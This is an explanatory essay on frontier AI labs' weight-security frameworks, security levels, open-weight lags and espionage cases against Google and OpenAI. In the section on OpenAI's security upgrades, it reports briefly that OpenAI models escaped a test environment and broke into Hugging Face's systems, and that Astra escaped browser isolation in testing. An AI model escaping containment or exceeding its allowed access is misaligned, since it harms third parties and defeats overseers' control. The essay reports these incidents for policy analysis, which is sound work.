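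Google's security levels have always been recommendations. Google DeepMind (2025) first attached them to particular thresholds that February. Under the current version, Google can go ahead without the recommended level if it decides its security is adequate, for example because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards, as long as OpenAI says so publicly and stays more careful than that developer.

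At least one change has tightened the rules. In April 2026 Google raised its security recommendation for the misuse thresholds to Level 2+. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* called this an improvement but criticised the framework's reliance on internal judgement. The higher level covers attacks by insiders and criminals, but still not by states.

### Greenblatt's threshold for SL5

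None of the three frameworks calls for SL5. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has proposed requiring SL5 for model weights when AI makes AI research about ten times as fast. Soon afterwards, he wants equally strong protection for algorithmic insights and against unauthorised use inside the lab, such as foreign agents using the lab's own computers and models to design weapons.

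The danger at this threshold is that a government with enough chips could use a stolen model that can do AI research to build better ones, and soon have models far more capable than the one it took. The lab that lost the model could no longer slow down to check that its next system was safe, because the thief might overtake it. Google gives a similar reason for recommending SL4 for fully automated research, and accepts that this level of security may substantially hinder innovation.

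Greenblatt acknowledges that "ten times" is ambiguous. It could mean that the methods for building AI improve ten times as fast, or that AI does as much for research as ten times the staff would. The second would speed up overall progress much less, only about threefold by one rough estimate, because experiments also need computing power. Greenblatt would still want SL5 in that case, but would be less confident that it was the most important thing.

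AI would probably reach Anthropic's threshold for automated research earlier. One way to cross it is for AI to double the overall rate of progress. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power grows threefold and methods become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling the rate would mean making two such years of progress in one, for a gain of 81 times. If computing power still grew only threefold, methods would have to become 27 times as efficient, which normally takes three years. That threefold speed-up in methods is well below Greenblatt's tenfold.

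So a lab that followed Anthropic's recommendation would have roughly SL4 by the time Greenblatt wanted SL5, and the policy has no higher threshold that would call for more security. A model that can do AI research is a likely target of an OC5 operation, so SL5 fits the likely attackers better.

This level of security may also be unachievable. Greenblatt's aim is an 80 to 90 per cent chance of stopping a Chinese operation from stealing the weights within two years, even if the operation is among China's top three priorities that year. In the same online discussion, someone with experience of high-security work replied that no known measures could protect a file in daily use that well, and that companies would never accept the isolation SL5 requires. The commenter favoured putting more effort into limiting the damage after a theft. Greenblatt thought a lab might soon need even stronger protection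 than SL5.

### When labs reached their thresholds

In 2025, the labs began to announce that their models had reached these thresholds, or that their tests could no longer rule this out.

| Date | Developer | Announcement |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached its threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons; applied ASL-3 protections |
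| By June 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an alert threshold for cyberattacks, an early warning short of the threshold itself |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | Treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI | Could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI | Concluded that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, its first model at that level in any area |

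Several of these announcements were precautionary. Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 without having shown that the model needed them. The evidence on Astra was more direct. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. In one test, it escaped the browser's isolation and ran commands on the computer running the browser.

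Labs have had little notice before their models reached a capability threshold. OpenAI warned in June 2025 that its models were approaching High capability in biology, and treated one as High the next month. It released its first High-capability model in cybersecurity about six months before concluding that it could no longer rule out Critical capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company reached the conclusion about Critical capability the night before the announcement, after only a few days of new test results.

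This weakens the argument that a danger-based rule is easy to check. Tests can show roughly when a model reaches *X*, but no test of a current model can identify *X − L*, which may be years earlier. The lab has to forecast that date, much as it would have to forecast a foreign government's interest. It has better evidence for forecasting the date, though, because it can watch its own models improve.

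### Whether labs have planned for their own thresholds

Critics mostly accept that security dates should depend on when models become dangerous, but complain that labs aren't preparing for this. Ladish argued in 2024 that AI companies were not on track to secure their weights, and their published plans have done little to change that. Where Anthropic and Google recommend SL4, neither promises to reach it unilaterally. For automated research, Anthropic plans to complete ambitious research projects on stopping the world's best-resourced attackers. This is useful preparation, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to having the defences in time.

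OpenAI is the clearest example because one of its models has already reached its highest threshold, Critical. OpenAI's 2025 framework left the security standard for Critical models to be defined later. When the framework came out, the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the Critical cyber threshold "extremely high". OpenAI's Astra model reached it less than a year and a half later.

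OpenAI then had to strengthen its security quickly. It encrypted saved copies of the model, tightened access to them, isolated Astra's workloads from the internet and paused work that did not yet meet the new requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some of the changes and part of the cost followed an incident in which other OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

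A supporter of the danger-based rule could count this as a success, since OpenAI slowed down until its safeguards caught up. Pausing also makes weights easier to protect, because a lab can lock away a file that nobody is using. But the weights existed before the new controls did, and a thief who copied them before then would still have them. The controls OpenAI could add in a few weeks also fall well short of SL5.

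OpenAI was mainly concerned with people misusing Astra and with the model taking unauthorised actions that could cause severe harm, rather than with spies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the encryption and access controls as part of securing the model's internal use, but doesn't specify which attackers they should stop. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI thinks these measures would defeat a standard operation by a leading intelligence service.

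The labs' main answer to their critics is that one company can't solve the problem alone. Anthropic argues that if it stopped to improve its security while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their influence. Google similarly believes its recommendations will work only if the whole field adopts them. The argument has some force, since a state that fails to steal one lab's model can try another's. But it also means that when a lab reaches SL4 depends on its competitors rather than on how dangerous its models are. A lab may agree that a model past its own threshold needs better protection and still wait for its rivals.

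Regulation could remove that excuse. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require frontier developers to secure the systems they control. Anthropic also wants independent bodies to judge whether developers have made an adequate case for safety. Critics suggest that, until such rules exist, a lab could at least say what security it would choose if it had no competitors, so that everyone could see how far it falls short.

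Labs also doubt that they could reach the highest levels without help. When Anthropic rewrote its policy, it cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was not yet possible. That is a good reason not to promise SL5 by a fixed date, but a weaker reason to delay groundwork such as choosing sites and designing hardware.

Finally, the lead time may shrink. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, and in November 2026 it announced that outside researchers would use its models to look for weaknesses in its defences. If AI can find and fix flaws faster than people, *L* falls and a lab can safely start later. But AI helps much more with software than with shielded buildings or new chips, so a lab counting on AI to shorten the work has more reason to start on buildings and hardware first.

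## The case that thefts before that point cost little, and the replies

A third view is that spies may well come early, but that this should not change the schedule because a theft before the danger date does little lasting harm. Newer models soon overtake the stolen model, free models are nearly as good, and the thief still needs chips to run it. The company bears most of the loss and can weigh it for itself. Strict security also slows research, including safety research.

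Few people hold the whole position, but some writers defend single parts of it. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, half-jokingly called people "security doomers" if they think that labs can't keep sophisticated states out, or that trying would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He said this view was reasonable but rejected it.

### How quickly stolen weights go out of date

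*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models over time on an index of general ability. In early June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 became the best publicly available closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) on that index. By the start of December, later versions had overtaken it, and so had Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot published on 4 November. A spy who copied Fable 5 on its first day would have had about five months before a better model was free to download.

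This short life limits what a stolen model is worth. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, guessed that a government might pay $100 million or more for one. But he doubted a stolen model had much financial value if open-weight models, which anyone can download, were only a couple of months behind. He also thought a thief couldn't make money by selling public access, because the original developer has more chips and lower costs.

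But in five months an intelligence service could use the model to find flaws in widely used software and break into networks, and it would keep what it found after the model was out of date. A thief can also get more than five months by taking a model that the lab is still using only internally. If the thief keeps its access to the lab, it can take the next model too.

Banerjee suggested that attackers might get only one chance, since a lab that discovered a theft would tighten its security. A state that believed this might save its attempt for a more valuable model, which would favour a later schedule. But Banerjee would not have been surprised if attackers got many chances, and a lab that never noticed a theft would not tighten its security in response.

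He made an exception for unreleased models that speed up AI research. His example was a model that makes research five times as fast, which a lagging country could use to overtake the leader. Such a model has probably crossed the labs' own thresholds for automated research, so a danger-based schedule would already require strong protection. A model that made research only 20 per cent faster might not cross any threshold, but it would gain the thief only about five extra weeks of progress over six months.

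### Open-weight models as a substitute

If a free model is almost as good as the stolen one, the thief gains only the difference. Several groups have tried to measure this difference. For each open-weight model, Raschka measured the time between the first day a public closed model had scored as well and the day the open-weight model became available. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, made a similar comparison using an index built from many tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared models by the length of the tasks they can complete.

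Two estimates cover hacking ability alone, one from AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, and the other from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on nine public tests and eight private ones, whose data developers can't see.

| Source | Ability measured | Date | Lag behind the best closed models |
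|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | 3 December 2026 | About 3 months for the best open-weight model, about 6 for the best American one |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 on a stricter comparison |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various | 2025 or later | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |

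Most of these lags are longer than the couple of months Banerjee had in mind, but they still partly support his argument. A government that wants help with ordinary programming or sorting documents can usually use a free model, and downloading one carries no diplomatic risk. Mozilla found that either kind of model could do tasks of under eight hours. Free models are also good enough for some attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which the Chinese model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

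Open-weight models are a weaker substitute for the hardest hacking tasks. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In July 2026, CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3, an earlier version of Moonshot's model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the testers gave it 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code inside web browsers. Kimi K3 never turned one into full control over what the program ran, while the most capable closed models succeeded on about 20. The testers also used a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times.

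Woodward and Rogoyski caution that the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the results don't describe what ordinary customers could do. But this is the right comparison for judging a theft, because a thief can remove the safeguards too. Even a lag of a few months can therefore mean a large difference in what an intelligence service could achieve.

The lag may also be longer than most of these figures suggest. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. It also notes that leading labs don't always release their best models, and Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. A thief who took a model three months before its release would gain those three months as well.

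The value of open-weight models as a substitute for stolen ones also depends on who is stealing. China's own companies make the best open-weight models, so a Chinese intelligence service would steal mainly to get ahead of what its country can already build. A government with no strong AI industry could use the same free models, but only while other countries' companies keep publishing them. Some open-weight models may also have gained part of their ability through distillation from closed ones. If so, they are poor evidence that copying does no harm, because they are partly the result of copying.

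### The chips a thief needs

A thief needs more hardware to run a stolen model that uses more computing power for each answer. Developers used to improve models mainly by using more computing power in training, but they increasingly use more while the model works on a problem. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argued that rapid growth in this second use would make securing the weights of closed models somewhat less important. If each task takes a hundred times as much computing power, a thief with the same chips can do only a hundredth as many tasks.

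A shortage of chips limits economic uses of a stolen model more than secret ones, since a few hacking teams need far fewer chips than a whole economy. It also does little to rule out China, the most likely thief. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China together have about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI, so a shortage constrains Russia or North Korea much more than China.

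A shortage of chips also makes methods that save computing power more valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models matched leading American ones on several tests with about a tenth of the computing power, partly because of better methods. DeepSeek still needed a lot of computing power. The widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million covered only the final run, not earlier research, and analysts estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

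### Why stolen methods can be worth more than a stolen model

The claim that stolen AI soon goes out of date is much weaker for algorithmic insights, because a thief can apply them to successive generations of models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that an insight loses this value when a better technique replaces it or when other developers discover it independently. The advantage can last from weeks to years, depending on the insight.

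To illustrate when the longer life matters with invented numbers, suppose a stolen model is worth 100 to the thief on its release day and its remaining value halves every six months. After *t* months, the thief has gained 100 × (1 − 2^(−*t*/6)), which approaches but never exceeds 100.

Now suppose the thief instead steals a method that cuts research costs by 10 per cent. The thief builds a new model every six months and would normally spend 200 on research for each, so the method saves it 20 per model.

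| Months after the theft | Total gained from the stolen model | Total saved by the stolen method |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50 | 20 |
| 12 | 75 | 40 |
| 18 | 87.5 | 60 |
| 24 | 93.8 | 80 |
| 30 | 96.9 | 100 |
| 36 | 98.4 | 120 |

The stolen method becomes the greater loss after two and a half years, with the thief's fifth new model. If the thief's research budget doubled every year, the savings would grow with it, and the method would become the greater loss after 18 months. Woodward and Rogoyski report that frontier costs multiply by between two and three and a half each year, so doubling is at the low end of their range.

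A good free substitute would also make the crossover come sooner. If an equally capable open-weight model appeared after six months and made the stolen one worthless, the thief would gain only 50 from the weights. A method that saved 20 per model would pass that total with the third model, again after 18 months. So anyone who argues that open-weight models make stolen weights worth little should worry more about stolen methods by comparison.

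The result reverses if the method doesn't stay secret for long. If another developer published it after two years, the thief would have saved 80, less than the 93.8 it could have gained from the stolen model by then. Many individual techniques probably stay secret only briefly. The case for protecting methods early is therefore strongest for techniques that outsiders are unlikely to rediscover soon, and for whole training recipes that combine many techniques.

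Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a state that can't use a stolen method itself could still sell it to a better-equipped government. Thiergart adds that stolen methods can help an attacker sabotage the company they came from, because the attacker learns how the company's systems work.

### Why methods are harder to protect

Protecting methods first is difficult because ideas leak much more easily than weights and so need the most intrusive security. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal insights, 38 of which also apply to weights. Most of the other six rely on people being able to see, hear or repeat an idea. They include drawing information out of a researcher in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder and learning from former employees.

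The experts they consulted were most concerned about human spying. They thought several attacks were feasible even for amateurs, because these attacks depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. An AI coding assistant with access to a company's whole code base adds another risk, because it can show employees material they aren't supposed to see.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call their levels for protecting insights ISL1 to ISL5. Each level includes the measures of those below it, and they assume that the company also protects its weights appropriately. The main tool is compartmentalisation, or dividing sensitive work so that few people know all of it.

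| Level | Meant to stop | Examples of what it adds | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Software that watches important devices and the network for attacks | Minimal |
| ISL2 | Opportunistic professionals (OC2) | Encrypted devices, sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, procedures for departing staff | Minimal |
| ISL3 | Criminal groups and insiders (OC3) | Formal compartments, no personal devices for research, monitoring of staff behaviour | Noticeable |
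| ISL4 | Standard state operations (OC4) | Encryption between compartments, strict rules on foreign travel, a duty to report relationships, a ban on AI coding assistants that run outside the company | Changes how the organisation works |
| ISL5 | Top-priority state operations (OC5) | Isolated and shielded buildings, vetted staff, nobody working in more than one top compartment, separate suppliers for each compartment | Severe |

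Brundage drew the opposite conclusion from the same difficulty. He suspected that protecting most algorithmic secrets would cost too much, and thought labs and governments should concentrate on weights. He argued that secrets matter only because someone can use them on computing hardware to make better weights or get more out of existing ones, and that who has the most capable weights is what matters in the end. He still thought some secrets deserve protection for a while.

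This is a good argument about where to spend money, but it doesn't show that leaked methods do little harm. A rival that uses them to train an equally capable model doesn't need to steal the weights, however well the lab guards them. ISL3 is a possible compromise. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that defence contractors already work under similar rules, and that frontier labs could probably start on these measures now. ISL3 would not reliably stop a standard state operation, but it would make insiders harder to use, and recruiting one is among the easier ways for a state to obtain an idea.

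### What strict security does to research

Brundage wants stronger protection for weights but concedes that this will slow labs down. If fewer employees can use a model directly, fewer can help improve it, and if a lab limits what each employee knows, fewer people can spot a mistake or suggest a solution. He thought no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so a measure that halved the speed of research, or drove researchers to a rival, would be "simply untenable" for a company acting alone.

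Thiergart, who is trying to make SL5 possible, also expects "prohibitive productivity costs" from the extreme compartmentalisation usual in secret government programmes. American labs employ many foreign researchers in critical positions, and government security clearances are too slow for the industry. Brundage thought some of the classic measures could destroy the advantage they are supposed to protect.

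As a rough calculation, suppose a lab is three months ahead of a rival that works at the lab's original speed. If security slows the lab's research by 10 per cent, the lead lasts two and a half years. If it slows research by 50 per cent, the lead lasts six months. But if the rival can steal the lab's methods and put them to use quickly, it might close most of the gap in a few weeks. A modest slowdown can therefore be worth accepting to keep methods secret, but a severe one probably isn't.

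The security engineer Alec Muffett rejects the whole approach and would protect weights about as carefully as a corporate strategy document. He thinks the history of the Unix operating system shows that the way to compete is to give technology away and stay ahead by innovating faster. A lab that works openly can benefit from outsiders' improvements, but speed alone doesn't secure a long lead if every new method leaks. A rival that receives each method a month late, and can use it at once, will stay about a month behind however fast the lab works.

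Strict security rules may slow safety research more than other research. Much safety research involves testing the newest models, for example by trying to make them misbehave or by looking for weaknesses in the systems that monitor them, and this requires broad access to the most capable models. Researchers who study how a model works internally may also need to move large amounts of data out of secure systems, which is hard to distinguish from theft. Under strict rules, both groups would wait longer for permission and have fewer colleagues to consult. A lab that adopted such rules years before the danger date would slow the research that is supposed to make later models safe.

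This is a strong objection to applying SL5 to everything early, but a weaker one to protecting weights. Brundage points out that almost nobody, including researchers at the labs, needs to handle the weights directly. Developers already let customers run models, and sometimes train them further, without giving out a copy. Safety researchers could do much of their work the same way, and use less sensitive models for some of the rest.

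The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted, on both sides of this debate, generally accepted that strong security would be costly and that it was necessary for stopping capable states. They disagreed about whether protecting a particular company's secrets was worth the disruption. A lab can't settle that by considering only its own losses, because other people may lose more from a theft.

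### Who bears the loss

A company knows better than a regulator how much a security measure would slow it down, but leaving the decision to the company makes sense only if it bears most of the loss from a theft. Brundage agreed that companies are right to care about cost, but pointed out that a company might be hacked without the public ever finding out. It would then lose neither money nor reputation, even if the theft harmed its users or national security.

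In the earlier example, a $500 million measure lowers the chance of theft from 30 to 10 per cent. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a theft would cost the company $1 billion and everyone else in the country $3 billion. The measure would reduce the company's expected loss by only $200 million, so the company would not buy it. But it would reduce the whole country's expected loss by $800 million, so the country would be better off if the company bought it.

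Part of that wider loss comes from policies that depend on keeping other countries behind. In June 2026, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and users in allied governments lost access without warning. A foreign intelligence service that had stolen the weights could have kept using the models. That theft would have undermined the policy, but the loss would not have appeared in Anthropic's accounts.

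Not everyone would count a narrower American lead as a loss. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights companies should keep secret, and they call it highly contested whether society gains or loses when general improvements in AI spread. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* suggests that better security might encourage countries to race harder, because winning a race to AGI is worth less if rivals can easily steal the winner's model. The post presents this only as a plausible effect. Better security could also reduce racing, since a leader that expects its model to be stolen has less reason to think it has time to slow down and make the next one safe.

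If the public bears much of the loss, it should arguably pay for some of the protection. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimates that SL5 could take five years of research and development, so a single company has little incentive to pay for it. Brundage proposed that governments and charities fund shared work, such as hardware that keeps weights encrypted while a model is running and free designs for systems that let staff use a model but not copy it. Companies could then adopt these measures at lower cost and with less disruption to their research.

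## Evidence of hacking, spying and recruitment aimed at AI labs

Public evidence of attempts to steal from AI labs is limited. It consists of a break-in at OpenAI, a phishing campaign against the company, criminal cases against one engineer at Google and another at OpenAI, and many general warnings from security companies and officials. In most of the individual cases, it is fairly clear what someone took or tried to take, but much less clear whether a government was behind it.

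Reports on AI and espionage often mix attacks on labs with attacks on other targets in which spies use AI models as tools. The same group can do both. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) describes suspected Chinese hackers who asked ChatGPT for help with software flaws and code while sending malicious emails to OpenAI's staff. Only the emails were an attack on a lab, because using a model through an ordinary account isn't an attempt to steal it. Anthropic (2026) describes a way of running autonomous attacks that it first documented in a suspected state-sponsored campaign in November 2025, and that every class of attacker it investigated has since adopted. Such cases suggest that spies find AI models useful, which gives them a reason to want better ones.

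### Break-ins and phishing

In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work, and copied details about the design of the company's technology, the New York Times reported in July 2024. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. Its executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

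If OpenAI was right that the hacker was a private individual, the break-in isn't evidence that a state was trying to steal from the company. It does suggest that a state could have done so easily, because an intelligence service can use any way in that a lone hacker can find. But OpenAI reached its conclusion without help from the FBI, which has more experience telling private hackers from government ones.

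The best-documented attempt by a suspected state group came in May 2024. The security company Proofpoint reported that a group it calls SweetSpecter had emailed fewer than ten people, all apparently with direct connections to one leading American AI organisation. OpenAI later said the group had targeted its employees. The sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help and attached a file that would have given the group control of the recipient's computer. Proofpoint thought the likely aim was to obtain non-public information about generative AI, partly because the group had picked out AI experts and wanted to reach "technical personnel".

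OpenAI's filters blocked the emails to work addresses before anyone received them. The group also wrote to some employees' personal accounts, which a company's filters don't usually cover, but OpenAI said these attempts also failed.

The link to the Chinese government is plausible but unproven. The malicious program was a customised version of an older tool that Chinese-speaking hackers often use, and the group's earlier campaigns contained traces of the Chinese language. Proofpoint said it had no further intelligence to strengthen the attribution, and couldn't tie the campaign to a particular state objective with high confidence. The group's other targets are perhaps better evidence of state involvement. They included a South Asian government organisation, an international media organisation and an American telephone company, a combination more likely to interest an intelligence service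 than a criminal gang or a business rival.

The group had chosen its targets carefully but spent little on its tools. It used a free email account and addresses that mostly seemed to be public. One of its files was nearly identical to one that another security company had described six months earlier. A single competent professional could have run the campaign in a few weeks.

Proofpoint noted that the campaign coincided with a Reuters report, on 8 May 2024, that the US government was working on further limits to Chinese access to generative AI. Proofpoint suggested that such limits might lead Chinese hackers to steal what Chinese companies couldn't get openly. But it first saw most of the malicious files on that day, so the hackers had probably started preparing before the report.

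SweetSpecter sent its emails a year before Anthropic became the first leading lab to announce that one of its models might have reached a dangerous-capability threshold. If the group works for a government, that government was willing to make a small effort to spy on AI labs before any model was dangerous, as far as the labs could tell.

Later evidence on hacking is broader but less specific. In June 2026 the security company CrowdStrike reported that Chinese hackers were escalating efforts to steal AI technology. According to The Washington Times (2026), CrowdStrike linked them to more than 58 per cent of the targeted, state-sponsored attacks on technology companies. CrowdStrike also said that Chinese hackers had maintained access to the systems of some North American technology organisations over long periods, and that one campaign by a group called Murky Panda had affected more than 340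 organisations in the United States.

These figures are weak evidence about AI labs. The 58 per cent is China's share of the attacks, so we can't tell from it how many there were or whether the number was growing. It also covers the whole technology industry, and a spy inside a software supplier may be after its customers rather than its AI. Murky Panda tried common passwords on many accounts, which takes little effort per target. The lasting access is more worrying, because a group must avoid detection for a long time to keep it, and access to a supplier could become a way into a lab.

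Google's threat intelligence team gave a less alarming account in February 2026. It said it had not observed state hacking groups directly attacking frontier models or generative AI products, though it had seen many attempts by companies and researchers to copy models through their public interfaces. Google is in a good position to notice such attacks because it develops frontier models, runs one of the world's largest email services and investigates break-ins for other companies.

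CrowdStrike and Google could both be right. Google was describing attacks on models and products, which might not include emails to a lab's engineers or a spy in its offices. A state could try to learn how a lab makes its models without attacking the models themselves.

There is also no public confirmation that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. Bengio and colleagues found none as of December 2025, and the main cases reported since then don't provide any. The people behind the Mythos Preview breach reportedly didn't reach the weights. In the two criminal cases against employees, prosecutors accused one employee of taking designs for computing systems and the other of recording conversations.

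### The Google case

Google engineer Linwei Ding's theft of chip documents, which Thiergart cited as a warning, is the most fully documented theft of AI secrets so far. The account below comes mainly from the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, published after his trial.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2022 to April 2023 | Ding copies files from Google's network to a personal cloud account |
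| About June 2022 | He discusses becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up |
| Early 2023 | He begins founding his own AI company in China, Zhisuan |
| Late 2023 | He applies for a government-sponsored talent plan in Shanghai |
| December 2023 | He downloads the files to his own computer and resigns less than two weeks later |
| March 2024 | Prosecutors indict him |
| February 2025 | Prosecutors expand the case to seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft |
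| January 2026 | A jury convicts him on all 14 counts |
| August 2026 | The judge acquits him of economic espionage but upholds the theft convictions |
| September 2026 | The judge sentences him to one day less than a year in prison |

Ding took detailed information about Google's own AI chips, a specialised network card and Google's systems built on graphics processors. He also took information about the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training AI models. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. None of the seven categories of trade secrets included a model or its weights.

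The theft took persistence but little skill. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that Ding copied text from internal documents into the notes application on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them. The government counted 1,255 transferred documents, or about 14,000 pages. The Justice Department's figure of more than 2,000 pages is lower, probably because it covers only material containing trade secrets.

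Since 2018 Google has used an AI program called Facade to look for suspicious patterns in what employees do and which documents they open, according to The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026). Ding nevertheless copied files for almost a year and was still working at Google months later. Many of the documents were open to more than 160,000 staff and contractors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, so opening them would not have looked unusual. His lawyers said he never used, transferred or sold the documents.

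The espionage case against him failed because the evidence of his intent dated from after the theft. Prosecutors had to prove that he intended or knew that his theft would benefit the Chinese government or a body it controlled. They had evidence from September and October 2023 that he wanted to work with such bodies, but they had told the jury that he committed the theft between May 2022 and April 2023. At a hearing in June 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to infer his earlier intentions from his later ones. Prosecutors replied that a jury could reasonably conclude that he had planned to work with them from the start.

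Judge Chhabria threw out all seven of a former Google engineer's espionage convictions on 20 August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. This doesn't mean that no government was involved. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains that the judge found prosecutors had proved a theft but not a connection to a state.

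Even if the espionage convictions had stood, they would not have shown that China had tried to steal from Google. Earlier in the case, Ding argued that the charge couldn't apply to him because no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Chhabria rejected the argument because the law doesn't require a government to be involved, Courthouse News reported. A thief can commit economic espionage by stealing on his own initiative in the hope that a foreign government will benefit.

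The talent plan is the clearest link to a government in the case. China uses such plans to attract people who can contribute to its economic and technological growth, and Ding's application promised to help raise the country's computing infrastructure to an international level. This is evidence that Chinese officials wanted AI expertise and would reward people who brought it. But talent plans are open to many kinds of specialist. An engineer who steals files and then applies to one is responding to the state's interest, but the state may not have funded the theft.

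The penalty was light compared with the maximum of ten years for each theft count. Ding also received two years of supervised release and had to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Miller puts Ding's fine at $2,500, while Business Today (2026) puts it at $25,000. An engineer who expects a punishment this light is easier for a state to recruit.

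The US government continued to treat the case as a matter of national security, imposing sanctions on five Chinese entities connected with Ding in October 2026 (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). By then he was appealing his remaining convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Officials can impose sanctions without proving their case to a jury, so the sanctions add little to the evidence that China directed him.

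### The recording device at OpenAI

Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The FBI arrested one of the company's engineers, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on 9 October. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) says the complaint alleges that he hid the device about two days before staff found it, although he had no authority to attend meetings in the room. Security cameras had filmed him near the room on several dates.

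Meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans, OpenAI's technical progress and its dealings with government. If the allegations are true, someone was seeking the kind of knowledge that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider hardest to protect, because people have to discuss it aloud. The device encrypted whatever it recorded, and it isn't publicly known whether anyone outside OpenAI obtained a recording.

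OpenAI called the recorder "sophisticated", according to Slashdot's *FBI Arrests Saudi OpenAI Employee For Planting Recording Device In Conference Room* (2026), quoting a CNBC report. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested after hiding recording device in conference room* describes a thumb-sized object with a microphone that could connect to a camera. But whoever hid it had wrapped it in toilet paper, and it lasted about two days. Getting someone into the building is the hard part of such an operation, and Alfozan, the arrested engineer, had worked for OpenAI since July 2025.

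The evidence that a state was involved is weaker than in the Google case. Prosecutors charged Alfozan with illegally intercepting conversations, an offence that doesn't require a connection to a foreign government. Officials spoke of foreign threats when they announced the arrest, but an employee's nationality is not evidence that his government sent him. A rival company or an investor might also pay for OpenAI's product plans. However, prosecutors often start with the charge that is easiest to prove, so the narrow charge is only weak evidence that no state was involved.

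### Recruitment and false applicants

Before listing its shares in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that people had tried to get jobs at the company under false identities and that it expected more attempts. *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the warning from Anthropic's filing with the American financial regulator. Anthropic could face legal trouble if the attempts had not happened, which makes its statement stronger evidence than the many possible risks that companies tend to list in these filings.

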